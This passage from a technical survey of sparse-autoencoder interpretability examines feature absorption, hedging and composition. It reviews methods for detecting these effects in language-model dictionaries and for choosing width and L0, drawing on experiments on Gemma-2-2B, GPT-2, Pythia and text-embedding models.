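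This is a weak test of absorption. Each nested child was active on only 1 in 32 of its parent's inputs, so even if every source belonged to a parent-child pair, full absorption would have saved at most about 2% of the total L1, compared with 10% for "city" and "capital". A latent also can't absorb a parent's direction cleanly if the dictionary has not come close to either atom. Plascencia lists several possible causes, including the one-layer encoder, the number of sources and the path of optimisation, but leaves open which is responsible. Training did reach the predicted optimum in the first absorption experiment, but its four perpendicular sources were a much easier problem. Language models are probably closer to Plascencia's setting than to that experiment in how densely concepts share dimensions, yet Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested.

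## Finding affected latents in a trained dictionary

In toy models, researchers can detect absorption directly by comparing each decoder direction with the true atom. The true atoms of a language model are unknown, so an analyst has only the activations, the trained dictionary, labels for a few concepts, and the option of training another dictionary.

### Counting co-occurrences

The quickest check needs only counts. For two concepts i and j, take the tokens where i is active and compute the share on which j is also active. If the share is 1, i implies j. An analyst with labels can list these implications before training a dictionary, and so identify the concepts whose directions the supports alone do not determine. A sample can miss exceptions, however. If j was active on all n tokens where i was active, the true exception rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 300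 capitals with no exceptions, that is 1%.

Without labels, one can only count how often latents are active together. If "city" and "capital" have separate latents, the "city" latent is active whenever the "capital" latent is, and this remains true under partial absorption. Under full absorption, the two are never active together. A list of implications among latents, like the one Peng and colleagues compiled, therefore omits every fully absorbed pair.

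One could instead look for pairs of latents that occur together less often than chance would predict. In the running example with full absorption, one latent is active on 20% of tokens and the other on 5%. If they were independent, they would occur together about 100 times in 10,000 tokens, but they never do. Latents for "dog" and "bird" might also never occur together, so the search needs a second criterion. The post *looking for feature absorption automatically* proposed comparing the latents' causal effects. If a latent for the word "short" has absorbed "starts with S", removing it should affect later layers in some of the same ways as removing the "starts with S" latent. The post searched dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, to find pairs of latents that never occurred together but had similar effects on the latents of a later layer.

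The search did not work, because pairs that looked like absorption turned up at both ends of the similarity scale. Some of the top pairs seemed unrelated, and others did occur together once somebody wrote a suitable prompt, even though the co-occurrence counts came from about a million prompts. Single-token latents are also a problem, since latents for "Barack" and "Obama" would have similar effects and could never be active on the same token, even though neither has absorbed the other.

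### Measuring absorption with labels

Chanin and colleagues avoided these problems by choosing a concept with free labels, the first letter of a word. Their prompts give a few words with their first letters and then a new word, whose first letter the model has to supply. They used Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders from Google DeepMind, and measured absorption in five steps:

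1. Train a probe for each letter. A probe is a linear classifier that takes an activation and predicts a label, here whether the word starts with that letter.
2. Find the latents that track the letter. Start with the single latent that predicts it best, and add another as long as this raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.)
3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
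4. On each such word, estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter would fall if each active latent were set to zero. The word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0, and if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. This is the absorption rate.

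The second step excludes ordinary feature splitting from the count. In one dictionary, for example, two latents split "starts with L", one for capital L and one for lowercase l. Neither latent alone classifies the letter well, but together they do, and an analyst can easily find and name both.

Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting examples, choosing values near the middle of ranges that gave similar results. Real splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1, whereas later additions raised it by less than 0.01. Most absorbing latents had a cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. Any value from 0.5 to 3.0 should work as well for the lead in the fourth step.

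### The word "short"

The best-documented case is in a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 seems to detect "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't activate on "short". Latent 1085 activates there instead, and it responds to variants of that word such as "SHORT".

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero had an effect of more than 6 on the model's preference for S, while the effect of every other latent was well below 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the experiment, the effect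 disappeared. The effect therefore came from the absorbed component.

Absorption affected the two latents very differently. If the probe gave the exact atom for "starts with S", and the atom for "short" were perpendicular to it, a cosine similarity of 0.12 would mean that latent 1085 has turned only about 7 degrees towards the parent. The "capital city" latent in the running example turned 45 degrees because the parent and child were equally strong in that example. An analyst who used latent 1085 as a direction for "short" would make only a small error, but using latent 6510 to find words that start with S would miss every occurrence of "short", and the examples that activate the latent most strongly would not show this gap.

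### Rates in Gemma Scope

The absorption rate was higher in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher at low L0. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear trend across layers. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in their own dictionaries, which they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B with either an L1 penalty or TopK.

In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Dvořák (2026) repeated the first-letter measurement on Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 latents at layer 12. The rate averaged 3.2%, falling from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 to 1.0% at an L0 of 445. In the sparsest dictionary, the latent that seemed to represent a word's first letter did not activate on about one word in eight. We would expect the rate to fall as L0 rises if absorption saves active latents, since saving one matters less when 445 can be active.

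These rates are probably too low. The method counts a word only if the main latents do not activate at all and a single other latent dominates, so it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By about layer 18, the model has copied the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it answers, so changing a latent at the word no longer affects the output. The method also needs labels, which can be generated automatically for first letters but not for a concept like "deception".

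### The SAEBench score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, replaced the ablation step with a projection. Each active latent contributes its strength times the dot product of its decoder direction with the probe's direction. Let m be the total contribution of the main latents, q the total of all positive contributions from other latents, and t the projection of the activation itself. If the probe classifies the word correctly and m is less than t, the score for that word is

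q / (q + m)

and otherwise it is 0. The dictionary's score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. Because nothing depends on the model's output, the score works at every layer.

The two measures differ most when absorption is incomplete or shared. The table applies them to one capital in the running example, with "city" as the labelled concept and a strength of 1. The row for partial absorption uses the values from the toy experiment with varying strengths.

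| How the dictionary represents "city" on a capital | Chanin and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| the "city" latent contributes 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the "city" latent contributes 0.22, the "capital" latent 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |
| the "capital" latent contributes 1 | 1 | 1 |
| two other latents contribute 0.5 each, with equal effects | 0 | 1 |

The projection score can also indicate absorption when there is none. The published settings include every other latent that makes a positive contribution, however small, and ignore negative ones. Suppose the "city" latent contributes 0.9, unrelated latents with a slight overlap contribute 0.3 in total, and others contribute −0.2. The contributions add up to 1 and no latent has absorbed anything, but the score is 0.3/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.25. Small overlaps like these are hard to avoid in a dictionary with many active latents.

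Dvořák compared the two approaches on a different property, whether a word is capitalized. The projection version looked for a single dominant latent, which is stricter than the published settings, but still reported absorption on 12% of words, against 3% for a random direction. The ablation version found none in 727 candidate words on Gemma-2-2B and none in 273 on the larger Gemma-2-9B, although the larger model was 91% accurate on the capitalization question. Dvořák concludes that the projection version over-reports here. This is plausible, but the ablation version would also give zero if several latents shared the direction, and only one property had enough data for the comparison. If ablation works at the layer being studied, it makes sense to run both versions and treat the cases where they agree as the more reliable ones.

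Karvonen and colleagues used the projection score to compare more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs. Absorption increased as width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly in a design meant for nested concepts, and a higher L0 reduced it. In Gemma Scope it kept increasing up to a million latents. Over the same range, reconstruction improved, and so did a language model's scores for how well individual latents can be explained. Someone choosing a dictionary by those two measures would therefore tend to pick one with more absorption.

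### Comparing encoder and decoder directions

Absorption changes the weights in a way that one can inspect without labels. In the family of solutions from the proof, the parent latent's encoder direction is the parent's atom minus δ times the child's, and the child latent's decoder direction is the child's atom plus δ times the parent's. If the atoms are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between each latent's encoder and decoder directions is 1/√(1 + δ²). This is 1 without absorption, 0.95 at δ = 0.32 and 0.71 under full absorption. The cosine similarity between the two latents' decoder directions becomes positive, while that between their encoder directions becomes negative. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this asymmetry between encoder and decoder to detect absorption, but warn that it may have other causes.

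Two independent concepts whose atoms are 45 degrees apart can produce the same encoder directions as an absorbed pair, because the encoder directions must lean apart to measure each concept without interference from the other. Counting co-occurrences would distinguish the two cases, since independent concepts sometimes occur together and absorbed latents don't. But if the two concepts are also mutually exclusive, this difference disappears. Activations of (1, 0) for ordinary cities and (1, 1) for capitals could come from perpendicular atoms for "city" and "capital", or from two mutually exclusive concepts with atoms 45 degrees apart. The data and the trained weights would be identical, so an analyst would need outside information, such as labels that mark capitals as cities.

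The asymmetry can also appear only in the parent's latent. *looking for feature absorption automatically* gives another exact solution, in which the child's latent fully absorbs the parent but uses a_c + a_p for both encoding and decoding, with an offset of −1. The encoder computes 2 − 1 = 1 on a capital and 1 − 1 = 0 on an ordinary city.

### Decomposing the decoder

If a latent stands for a combination, its decoder direction should be a sum of simpler directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) with a meta-SAE, a second sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of the first. The first autoencoder, for GPT-2 Small, had 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each decoder direction.

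Many of the decompositions make sense. A latent for Albert Einstein splits into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The last part fits the first-letter results, because we would expect to find an absorbed letter in a latent for a specific word. To test the decompositions more widely, Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition leaves out much of the typical latent.

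They also compared dictionaries of different widths, from 768 to 98,304 latents, by adding latents from a wider dictionary to a narrower one. If the reconstruction improves, the narrower dictionary lacked that information, and if it gets worse, the dictionaries overlap and the combined one represents the same thing twice. For GPT-2, latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the narrower dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. The 1,536-latent dictionary had 657 such latents relative to the 768-latent one, and adding them reduced the squared error by almost 10%. Some of the overlapping latents were close to several latents in the narrower dictionary, as a latent for "blue square" would be to "blue" and "square", which makes them good candidates for compositions of those latents.

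Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible concepts. That seems right, but their method doesn't recover such a list, because a meta-SAE is itself a sparse dictionary and has the same ambiguities. It can isolate "city" if "capital city", "port city" and "holy city" all have latents, since all three contain "city". If "capital" appears in only one latent, the meta-SAE has little basis for separating it from the rest of that latent. The problem is worse for colours and shapes. The nine directions for "red square", "blue circle" and so on each contain one colour and one shape in equal amounts, which leaves the same freedom in choosing directions as the original activations did. A meta-SAE could therefore show that these latents are composite without determining the direction of "red".

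### Testing combined inputs

Composition and absorption both change which latents are active when concepts are combined. If every concept had its own latent, the latents active for a combined input would be the union of those active for the separate inputs. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026) tested this first on synthetic activations with 70 known features. In sufficiently wide dictionaries, the active latents came close to the union.

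One test on language models put up to five adjectives in front of each of 200 nouns, as in "This is a yellow shovel", and recorded the active latents only at the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active for the bare noun should stay active. But typically 20% to 60% of them became inactive, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. The general pattern held for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

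Absorption would produce losses like these. In the running example, going from an ordinary city to a capital switches off the "city" latent, while adding a river switches off nothing. But Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main explanation, because they found similar losses in dictionaries designed to reduce it. Most of the lost latents were also close to their activation threshold at the noun and showed no sign of strong suppression. An absorbed parent's latent could show the same pattern, since its encoder cancels the parent's contribution, so this observation does not establish whether absorption caused the losses.

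A more basic limitation is that the test assumes combining two features means adding their directions. This is true in the synthetic data, but in a language model the adjective can change the activation at the noun in any way, and the model may represent "shovel" differently after "yellow". The test could therefore fail because of the model as well as the dictionary. TopK autoencoders also fail because they always have k active latents, so any new latent has to displace an old one. The result is most useful as a warning against reading the active latents as a list of the concepts in the input.

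### Retraining with new seeds

One can also retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start. Nelson and colleagues compare two runs by their matched decoder directions and by their codes. To compare the codes, they divide, for each input, the number of matched latents active in both runs by the number active in at least one.

For TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, the directions had an average similarity of 0.813, but the supports overlapped by only 0.398, which means that about 23 of the 40 active latents in each run were shared. The other designs in the table are the modified versions that did very well on synthetic data.

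| Autoencoder | Squared error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| with negative latents | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| and a term that keeps co-active atoms distinct | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| and a more powerful encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On Pythia-160M, the version in the last row had the best reconstruction but the worst agreement between runs, so neither a low error nor success on artificial data guarantees that two runs will agree. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement mainly to optimisation.

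Directions and codes need separate comparisons because even a fixed dictionary can allow several codes for the same activation, as with the three atoms in the plane. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that two encoders for one dictionary can reconstruct the data equally well but activate different latents on some inputs.

Averages can also hide absorption. Suppose one run finds the true atoms of the running example and the other fully absorbs "city" into "capital". The matched directions have similarities of 1, 1 and 0.71, for an average of 0.90. The supports differ on every capital, but their average overlap is still 0.91 over all tokens with an active latent, because most of those tokens are not about capitals. A similarity threshold can hide absorption too. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7 in another dictionary of the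 same width, but "capital city" would also count as a match for "capital" at that threshold. To find absorption, an analyst has to look at individual pairs and at the inputs on which their codes differ.

If both runs absorb the parent because doing so lowers the loss, their directions and supports match perfectly, and comparing the runs cannot expose the absorption. *looking for feature absorption automatically* describes a related case, where a second dictionary is used to examine the first. If both have absorbed the same pair, removing "capital city" from the first affects only "capital city" in the second, and removing "city, not capital" affects only its own counterpart, so the two latents seem unrelated.

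Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement, because two different directions for the same concept cannot both be its atom. Changing the objective along with the seed makes agreement more informative. If a direction moves when the width or sparsity changes, that setting helped determine it. A direction that stays the same is better supported, but it could still be an absorbed one, because full absorption can be the best solution over a wide range of penalties.

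## Choosing width and sparsity when concepts are correlated

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to choose its width and, directly or through a penalty, its L0. When concepts are correlated, a poor choice of either can distort even the directions that the data determine. In the running example, tokens about ordinary cities determine the direction of "city", but a dictionary with too few latents will still get it wrong.

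### Too few latents

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied the smallest case, an autoencoder with a single latent and activations made from two perpendicular atoms of strength 1. In their nested experiment, the first source was active on 25% of inputs and the second on 5%, only when the first was active. These are the same frequencies as "city" and "capital". The latent learned a mixture of the two, with about a quarter as much "capital" as "city".

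Squared error alone explains this. A latent along "city" reconstructs ordinary cities perfectly but leaves an error of 1 on every capital, or 0.05 averaged over all tokens. Tilting the latent towards "capital" adds a small error on ordinary cities but removes a larger one on capitals. The average error is lowest, at 0.038, when the latent contains 0.24 times as much "capital" as "city" and points 13 degrees away from the "city" atom. If three quarters of cities were capitals, the best direction would be 40 degrees away. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging.

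For other kinds of correlation, suppose the latent has strength 1 when the first source is active and 0 otherwise. The constant vector b then fits the average activation without the first source, and the decoder direction fits the difference between the averages with and without it. The decoder direction therefore contains the second atom, weighted by the second source's frequency when the first is active minus its frequency when the first is inactive.

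| Relation | Second source active, given the first | Given no first | Predicted weight | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | no mixing |
| Nested | 20% | 0% | +0.2 | positive, about a quarter |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | +0.1 | positive with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | negative, even with a stronger penalty |

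In the independent case, b contained the second atom with weight 0.2, as the calculation predicts. In the nested case, the share was slightly above the prediction because the trained latent also activates a little more strongly on capitals.

The sparsity penalty discourages mixing only when the sources have an ordinary positive correlation. In that case, a mixed latent also activates on inputs that contain only the second source, and a strong penalty makes this extra activity add more to the loss than mixing saves. In the nested case, no such inputs exist, and a negative share of the second source makes the latent activate less on that source, so the penalty discourages neither kind of mixing. A narrow dictionary's latent for "river" could therefore include a small negative share of "desert", even though deserts are not part of the concept.

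With a second latent, the autoencoder recovered both atoms in the two correlated cases, even with the weak penalty. For a nested pair, a second latent replaces hedging with absorption. An analyst can detect absorption by looking for a difference between the encoder and decoder directions, but this check would miss hedging, which changes both directions in the same way.

### Measuring hedging in language models

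Without known atoms, one can still observe what happens when a dictionary gets more room. Chanin and colleagues take a trained dictionary, make a copy with N extra latents, and continue training both on the same text. If an old latent contained part of a concept that now has its own latent, that part should disappear from the old one. Let δᵢ be the decoder direction of old latent i in the extended dictionary, minus its direction in the other one. The hedging degree is the average over all old latents of

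‖projection of δᵢ onto the new latents‖ − ‖projection of δᵢ onto N random directions‖

where each projection is onto the subspace that the N decoder directions span. The measure ignores the encoder because a new child latent that absorbs its parent changes the parent's encoder direction but not its decoder direction.

Chanin and colleagues used N = 64 on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with dictionary widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was far higher in dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer latents than in wider ones, but every dictionary showed some. A very low L0 also increased hedging in BatchTopK dictionaries, though much less than a small width did. The layer made little difference.

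It is hard to tell from these numbers how much hedging occurs. The new latents probably lie in directions where activations vary a lot, and so do many other changes that training makes, so the hedging degree could be slightly positive without any hedging. The measure itself also produces part of the trend with width. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half but a dictionary of 65,536 by only 0.1%, and most latents in the larger dictionary are unrelated to the new ones. Its average could be low even if there is a lot of hedging over concepts that still have no latent.

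One example makes hedging itself more believable. Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and the new latent learned to respond to CSS style sheets in HTML pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets. Hedging is expected in a latent for a related, more general concept like this.

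### Too few active latents

A dictionary with a latent for every concept can still be unable to activate enough of them at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows this with five perpendicular atoms in 20 dimensions. Each source is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2.0. The first source has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other.

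A BatchTopK autoencoder with five latents and an L0 of 2.0 recovered all the atoms. Another started from the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, but training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the last four sources each gained a positive component of the first atom and no component of each other's atoms. With correlations of −0.4, the components of the first atom were negative. These components grew with the strength of the correlation and disappeared when it was zero. Mixing also increased as L0 fell further, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the atoms.

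Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that such mixing lowers the error in a smaller model with two atoms and at most one active latent per input. Let the second latent point along the second atom, and tilt the first latent by an angle θ from the first atom towards the second. If both atoms have strength 1, the error is sin²θ when the first source is active alone and 1 − sin 2θ when both are active. With probabilities P₁ and P₁₂ for these two cases, the average error is

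P₁ sin²θ + P₁₂(1 − sin 2θ)

For small θ, the first term grows with θ² but the second falls in proportion to θ, so some tilt helps if the sources ever occur together. The best angle satisfies tan 2θ = 2P₁₂/P₁, which gives 32 degrees if the first source occurs with the second as often as it occurs alone.

This proof requires co-occurrence but not correlation, so it predicts mixing even for independent sources, yet no mixing appeared in the experiment at zero correlation. The proof leaves out the constant vector b, which may explain the difference. As in the single-latent case, b can supply the average of whatever the active latents omit.

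A larger simulation had 50 sources in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true atoms under the same limit. Researchers often compare autoencoder designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and doing so here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

An L0 of 18 was also harmful but left many latents correct, whereas an L0 of 5 damaged all of them. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training recovered the atoms, but raising it from 2 to 11 still left many latents wrong. If the true L0 is unknown, starting too high therefore seems safer than starting too low.

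### Choosing L0 from the decoder

Mixing gives latents shared components, which makes their decoder directions more similar or more opposed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose training dictionaries at several values of L0 and computing the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions in each. In their simulations with 50 sources, this average was lowest at the true L0. The minimum stayed close to the true L0 when they placed the 50 atoms in a 40-dimensional space.

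The curve had a clear minimum for a dictionary with 32,768 latents on Llama 3.2 1B, but was nearly flat over a wide range on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B. In both models, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Dictionaries with an L0 near 200 were also the best at sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify inputs by a labelled concept. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

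They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low. A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2B, some latents seemed to become purer and others more mixed.

Average cosine similarity between atoms has a further limitation when concepts are nested. An analyst can add a multiple of the parent's direction to the child's without changing the reconstruction, and if the two atoms have a positive cosine similarity, some permitted multiple makes them perpendicular. A low average similarity then reflects a convention about the child's direction. An analyst could use the measure to help avoid absorption, which makes the atoms for "capital city" and "port city" similar, but not to show that the atoms for "capital" and "city" are perpendicular.

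The right L0 also depends on width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained only 25 latents on the 50 sources, the average similarity was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of active sources among the 25 most frequent. Hedging remained at that L0 because the other 25 sources had no latents.

### The phase-diagram study

Plascencia's experiment varied width and sparsity together with nesting, and no autoencoder recovered all the atoms. The full grid has 11 levels of nesting, five L1 penalties from 0.0001 to 0.01, and widths of 128, 256 and 512 for 256 atoms. The 200 strict runs cover ten of these 165 combinations, and the 3,300 faster runs cover all of them. A third of the faster runs had only 128 latents, so they could not have recovered all 256 atoms.

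Width had the clearest effect. In the strict runs with half the pairs nested and a penalty of 0.001, doubling the width from 256 to 512 raised the share of atoms with a close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.95) from 0.1% to 3.6%. The typical atom's similarity to its best latent rose from 0.57 to 0.71. At width 256, a penalty of 0.003 gave the best directions, with a typical similarity of 0.73, and raising it to 0.01 made them worse.

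The nesting axis, at a width of 256 and a penalty of 0.01, gave these results:

| Pairs that are nested | True active sources | Active latents | Typical best similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8.0 | 123 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 123 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 6.1 | 122 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 4.9 | 120 | 0.54 |
| all | 4.1 | 115 | 0.47 |

The decline in the last two rows could come from nesting, but Plascencia points out that nesting also makes the children rarer. A source active on one input in 32 when unnested is active on only one in 1,024 as a child. Separating the two effects would require a comparison at equal frequencies.

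L0 was also far too high in every row, and no other penalty brought it close to the true value. The study therefore provides little evidence about how nesting affects a dictionary with the correct L0.

### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about width. They begin with an exact result about dictionaries of different sizes. It assumes that each activation is a sum of at most K of M atoms with non-negative strengths, and that every set of K atoms occurs with richly varied strengths. It also assumes that combinations of up to 2K directions never come close to cancelling out in any of the dictionaries being compared.

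Under these assumptions, every exact dictionary needs at least K active latents on some input, and at least 2K if it has fewer than M latents. An exact dictionary with M latents and at most K active on each input has the true atoms.

The second claim is new. Its proof links each true atom to the latents that reconstruct it in a rival dictionary. If the rival dictionary needs fewer than 2K active latents, any K true atoms together use at most 2K − 1 of its latents, because all mixtures of those atoms must lie in the span of one set of active latents. A counting argument then shows that each true atom can be paired with a different latent, so the rival dictionary has at least M latents.

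Absorption and composition arise where this theorem's assumptions fail, so they don't contradict it. Not every set of atoms occurs, because "capital" never occurs without "city". In the simplest examples of colours and shapes, the strengths don't vary either.

In practice a dictionary is smaller than M and only approximate. The recovery principle covers this case. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms except the m most frequent. Consider a dictionary with m latents and at most K active, whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Under conditions on how freely concepts and strengths vary, it recovers both the direction and the activation pattern of every atom with

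pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

to any chosen accuracy. C depends on the accuracy and the conditions, but not on m or M.

Keeping the m most frequent atoms and dropping the rest would give an error of at most K · T(m), so the trained dictionary's error can't be much larger. If atom i is frequent enough, the dictionary must then accurately reconstruct most of the supports that contain it. To do so, it has to match the subspaces of those supports, and intersecting those subspaces isolates the atom, as in the earlier uniqueness proofs. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so rarer atoms also satisfy the condition.

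The guarantee covers few atoms. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, so atom i qualifies when i is at most √(m/C). Even with C = 1, only 64 atoms qualify for 4,096 latents and 362 for 131,072. The proof gives a C above 10³⁰⁰⁰ when K = 32, so no atoms qualify in any realistic dictionary. Peng and colleagues don't regard their bound as tight, and much more was recoverable in their simulations. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect frequent atoms to survive as width grows, but it doesn't predict how many will.

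The hierarchical version replaces single atoms with families of one parent and two children. Whenever the parent is active, exactly one child is too. If the parent is frequent enough compared with families outside the m/3 most frequent, the dictionary recovers the activation patterns of the parent and both children. It doesn't necessarily recover their directions, because a child's direction is not unique.

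This result is compatible with the proof that absorption lowers the loss because the two rest on different assumptions. In the hierarchical theorem, the strengths of parent and child vary over their whole range, so a single latent for both can't reconstruct them well. The dictionary can also use K active latents without a penalty. In the proof about absorption, the strengths are constant and every reduction in activity lowers the L1 penalty.

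### Why a parent might disappear and return

Peng and colleagues illustrate their prediction with the concepts "pet", "cat" and "dog", where every pet is a cat or a dog. With one latent for all three concepts, the best direction is twice "pet" plus "cat" plus "dog". This is hedging, and the latent is active on every pet. With two latents, the best direction for one is "pet" plus "cat" and for the other is "pet" plus "dog", so neither is active on every pet. With three, each concept can have its own latent, so one latent can again be active on every pet.

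Extra width alone is not enough for the last step. If all strengths are constant, the two-latent dictionary already reconstructs every pet perfectly with one active latent, so a third latent would not reduce the error. If "pet" and "cat" have separate strengths, a third latent could reduce the error, but only if the limit on active latents allows both to be active at once.

Peng and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on embeddings of about 90 million texts, produced by Gemini's embedding model and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The widths ran from 512 to 131,072, doubling each time. They raised k with width, using 32 for the four smallest widths, 64 for the next three, and 128 for the two largest.

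At a width of 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions matched a direction in every larger dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Matching by activations instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More frequent latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. A smaller proportion of directions persisted at other widths, with 59.2% for Gemini at 512 and 48.5% at 32,768. But two runs at 32,768 that differed only in their random seed shared just 54.5% of their directions, so a large part of the loss at that width may have little to do with width.

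Persistence is weaker evidence about nested concepts, because at a threshold of 0.7 a latent could count as persistent even if its direction changed from absorbed to separate. Simulations with nested sources suggest that activation patterns are more stable than directions. Between 92% and 99% of latents had a counterpart with similar activations in every wider dictionary. The share with a counterpart in a similar direction was 62% at width 128 and rose to 92% at width 2,048. Either the freedom in the child's direction or hedging in the narrow dictionaries would produce such a gap.

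Peng and colleagues ran a more direct test using labels. For each concept, they chose the latent and activation threshold that best classified the training examples, then measured the F1 score on new examples. The concepts were the first letters of words, cities grouped by country and continent, and living things classified from kingdom to genus. Average scores were highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level, for both parent and child concepts.

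The letter A shows the predicted fall and return. The table groups words by their first two letters and gives the share of each group on which the selected "starts with A" latent is active in the Gemini dictionaries.

| Width | Active latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

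In the middle row, the dictionary had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each latent's direction included part of the "starts with A" direction. This is absorption in the usual sense, and it had mostly disappeared at the largest width.

But the last row differs from the others in k as well as width. When Peng and colleagues retrained three of the smaller dictionaries (but not the one with 2,048 latents) with k = 128, the fall disappeared. They suggest that parents may disappear more because of too strict a limit on active latents than because of width itself.

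A larger k lowers the share of persistent directions in small dictionaries. At a width of 4,096, the share fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that the best L0 is lower for a narrower dictionary. A k large enough to keep a parent active on all its children may be too high for many other latents.

### Does more width help or hurt?

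These results appear to contradict the measurements on language models, where absorption rose with width. Karvonen and colleagues saw it increase in dictionaries of up to a million latents, far beyond the width at which Peng and colleagues found that parent concepts returned.

Sparsity probably explains part of the difference. Absorption falls steeply as L0 rises, so increasing k fourfold could hide an effect of width. The retrained dictionaries are more informative because they hold k at 128 while width changes, and in them greater width did not make parents disappear. Width may cause absorption only when few latents can be active, since a wide dictionary then has latents for specific concepts but can't also activate the general ones.

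The measures also differ in that F1 includes false alarms and absorption rates do not, and the researcher selects a new latent at each width. Suppose a latent activates on 90% of the words it should, and 70% of its activations are correct. Its counterpart in a wider dictionary activates on 80% of those words, and 95% of its activations are correct. The share of missed words doubles from 10% to 20%, but F1 rises from 0.79 to 0.87.

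The remaining errors are also of similar size. At 131,072 latents, the "starts with A" latent still missed 2% to 7% of the words in three of the four groups in the table, while the first-letter absorption rate in the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope dictionaries averaged about 3%. Some of the missed words may have latents of their own, as "short" did in Gemma-2-2B. Each increase in width can add a more specific level to the hierarchy, so a parent latent can recover from absorption by two-letter-prefix latents and still lose individual words.

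The difference between the models is the hardest to assess. For the letter test, the embedding models received single words, whereas Gemma-2-2B's activations come from tokens in context. Those activations may involve more concepts and so require more latents, with more of them active at once. If so, even a million latents could be too few for parents to return. That would reconcile the findings, but it also makes the prediction hard to refute, because parents could always return at a greater width. A useful test would require training dictionaries on one language model over a grid of widths and L0 values, and reporting both missed words and false alarms for the same parents.

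If a parent concept is missing from a wide dictionary, retraining with more active latents per input is a better first step than reducing the width. A narrower dictionary might restore a latent that is active on every child, but hedging would then mix the children's directions into that latent.

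## Dictionaries designed for nested and grouped concepts

Changing the width or L0 doesn't change the rest of the training objective, which treats all latents alike. Several newer designs instead build an assumption about how concepts are related into the loss or the encoder. This assumption may determine directions that the data don't, so we need to know what each design assumes as well as how well it scores.

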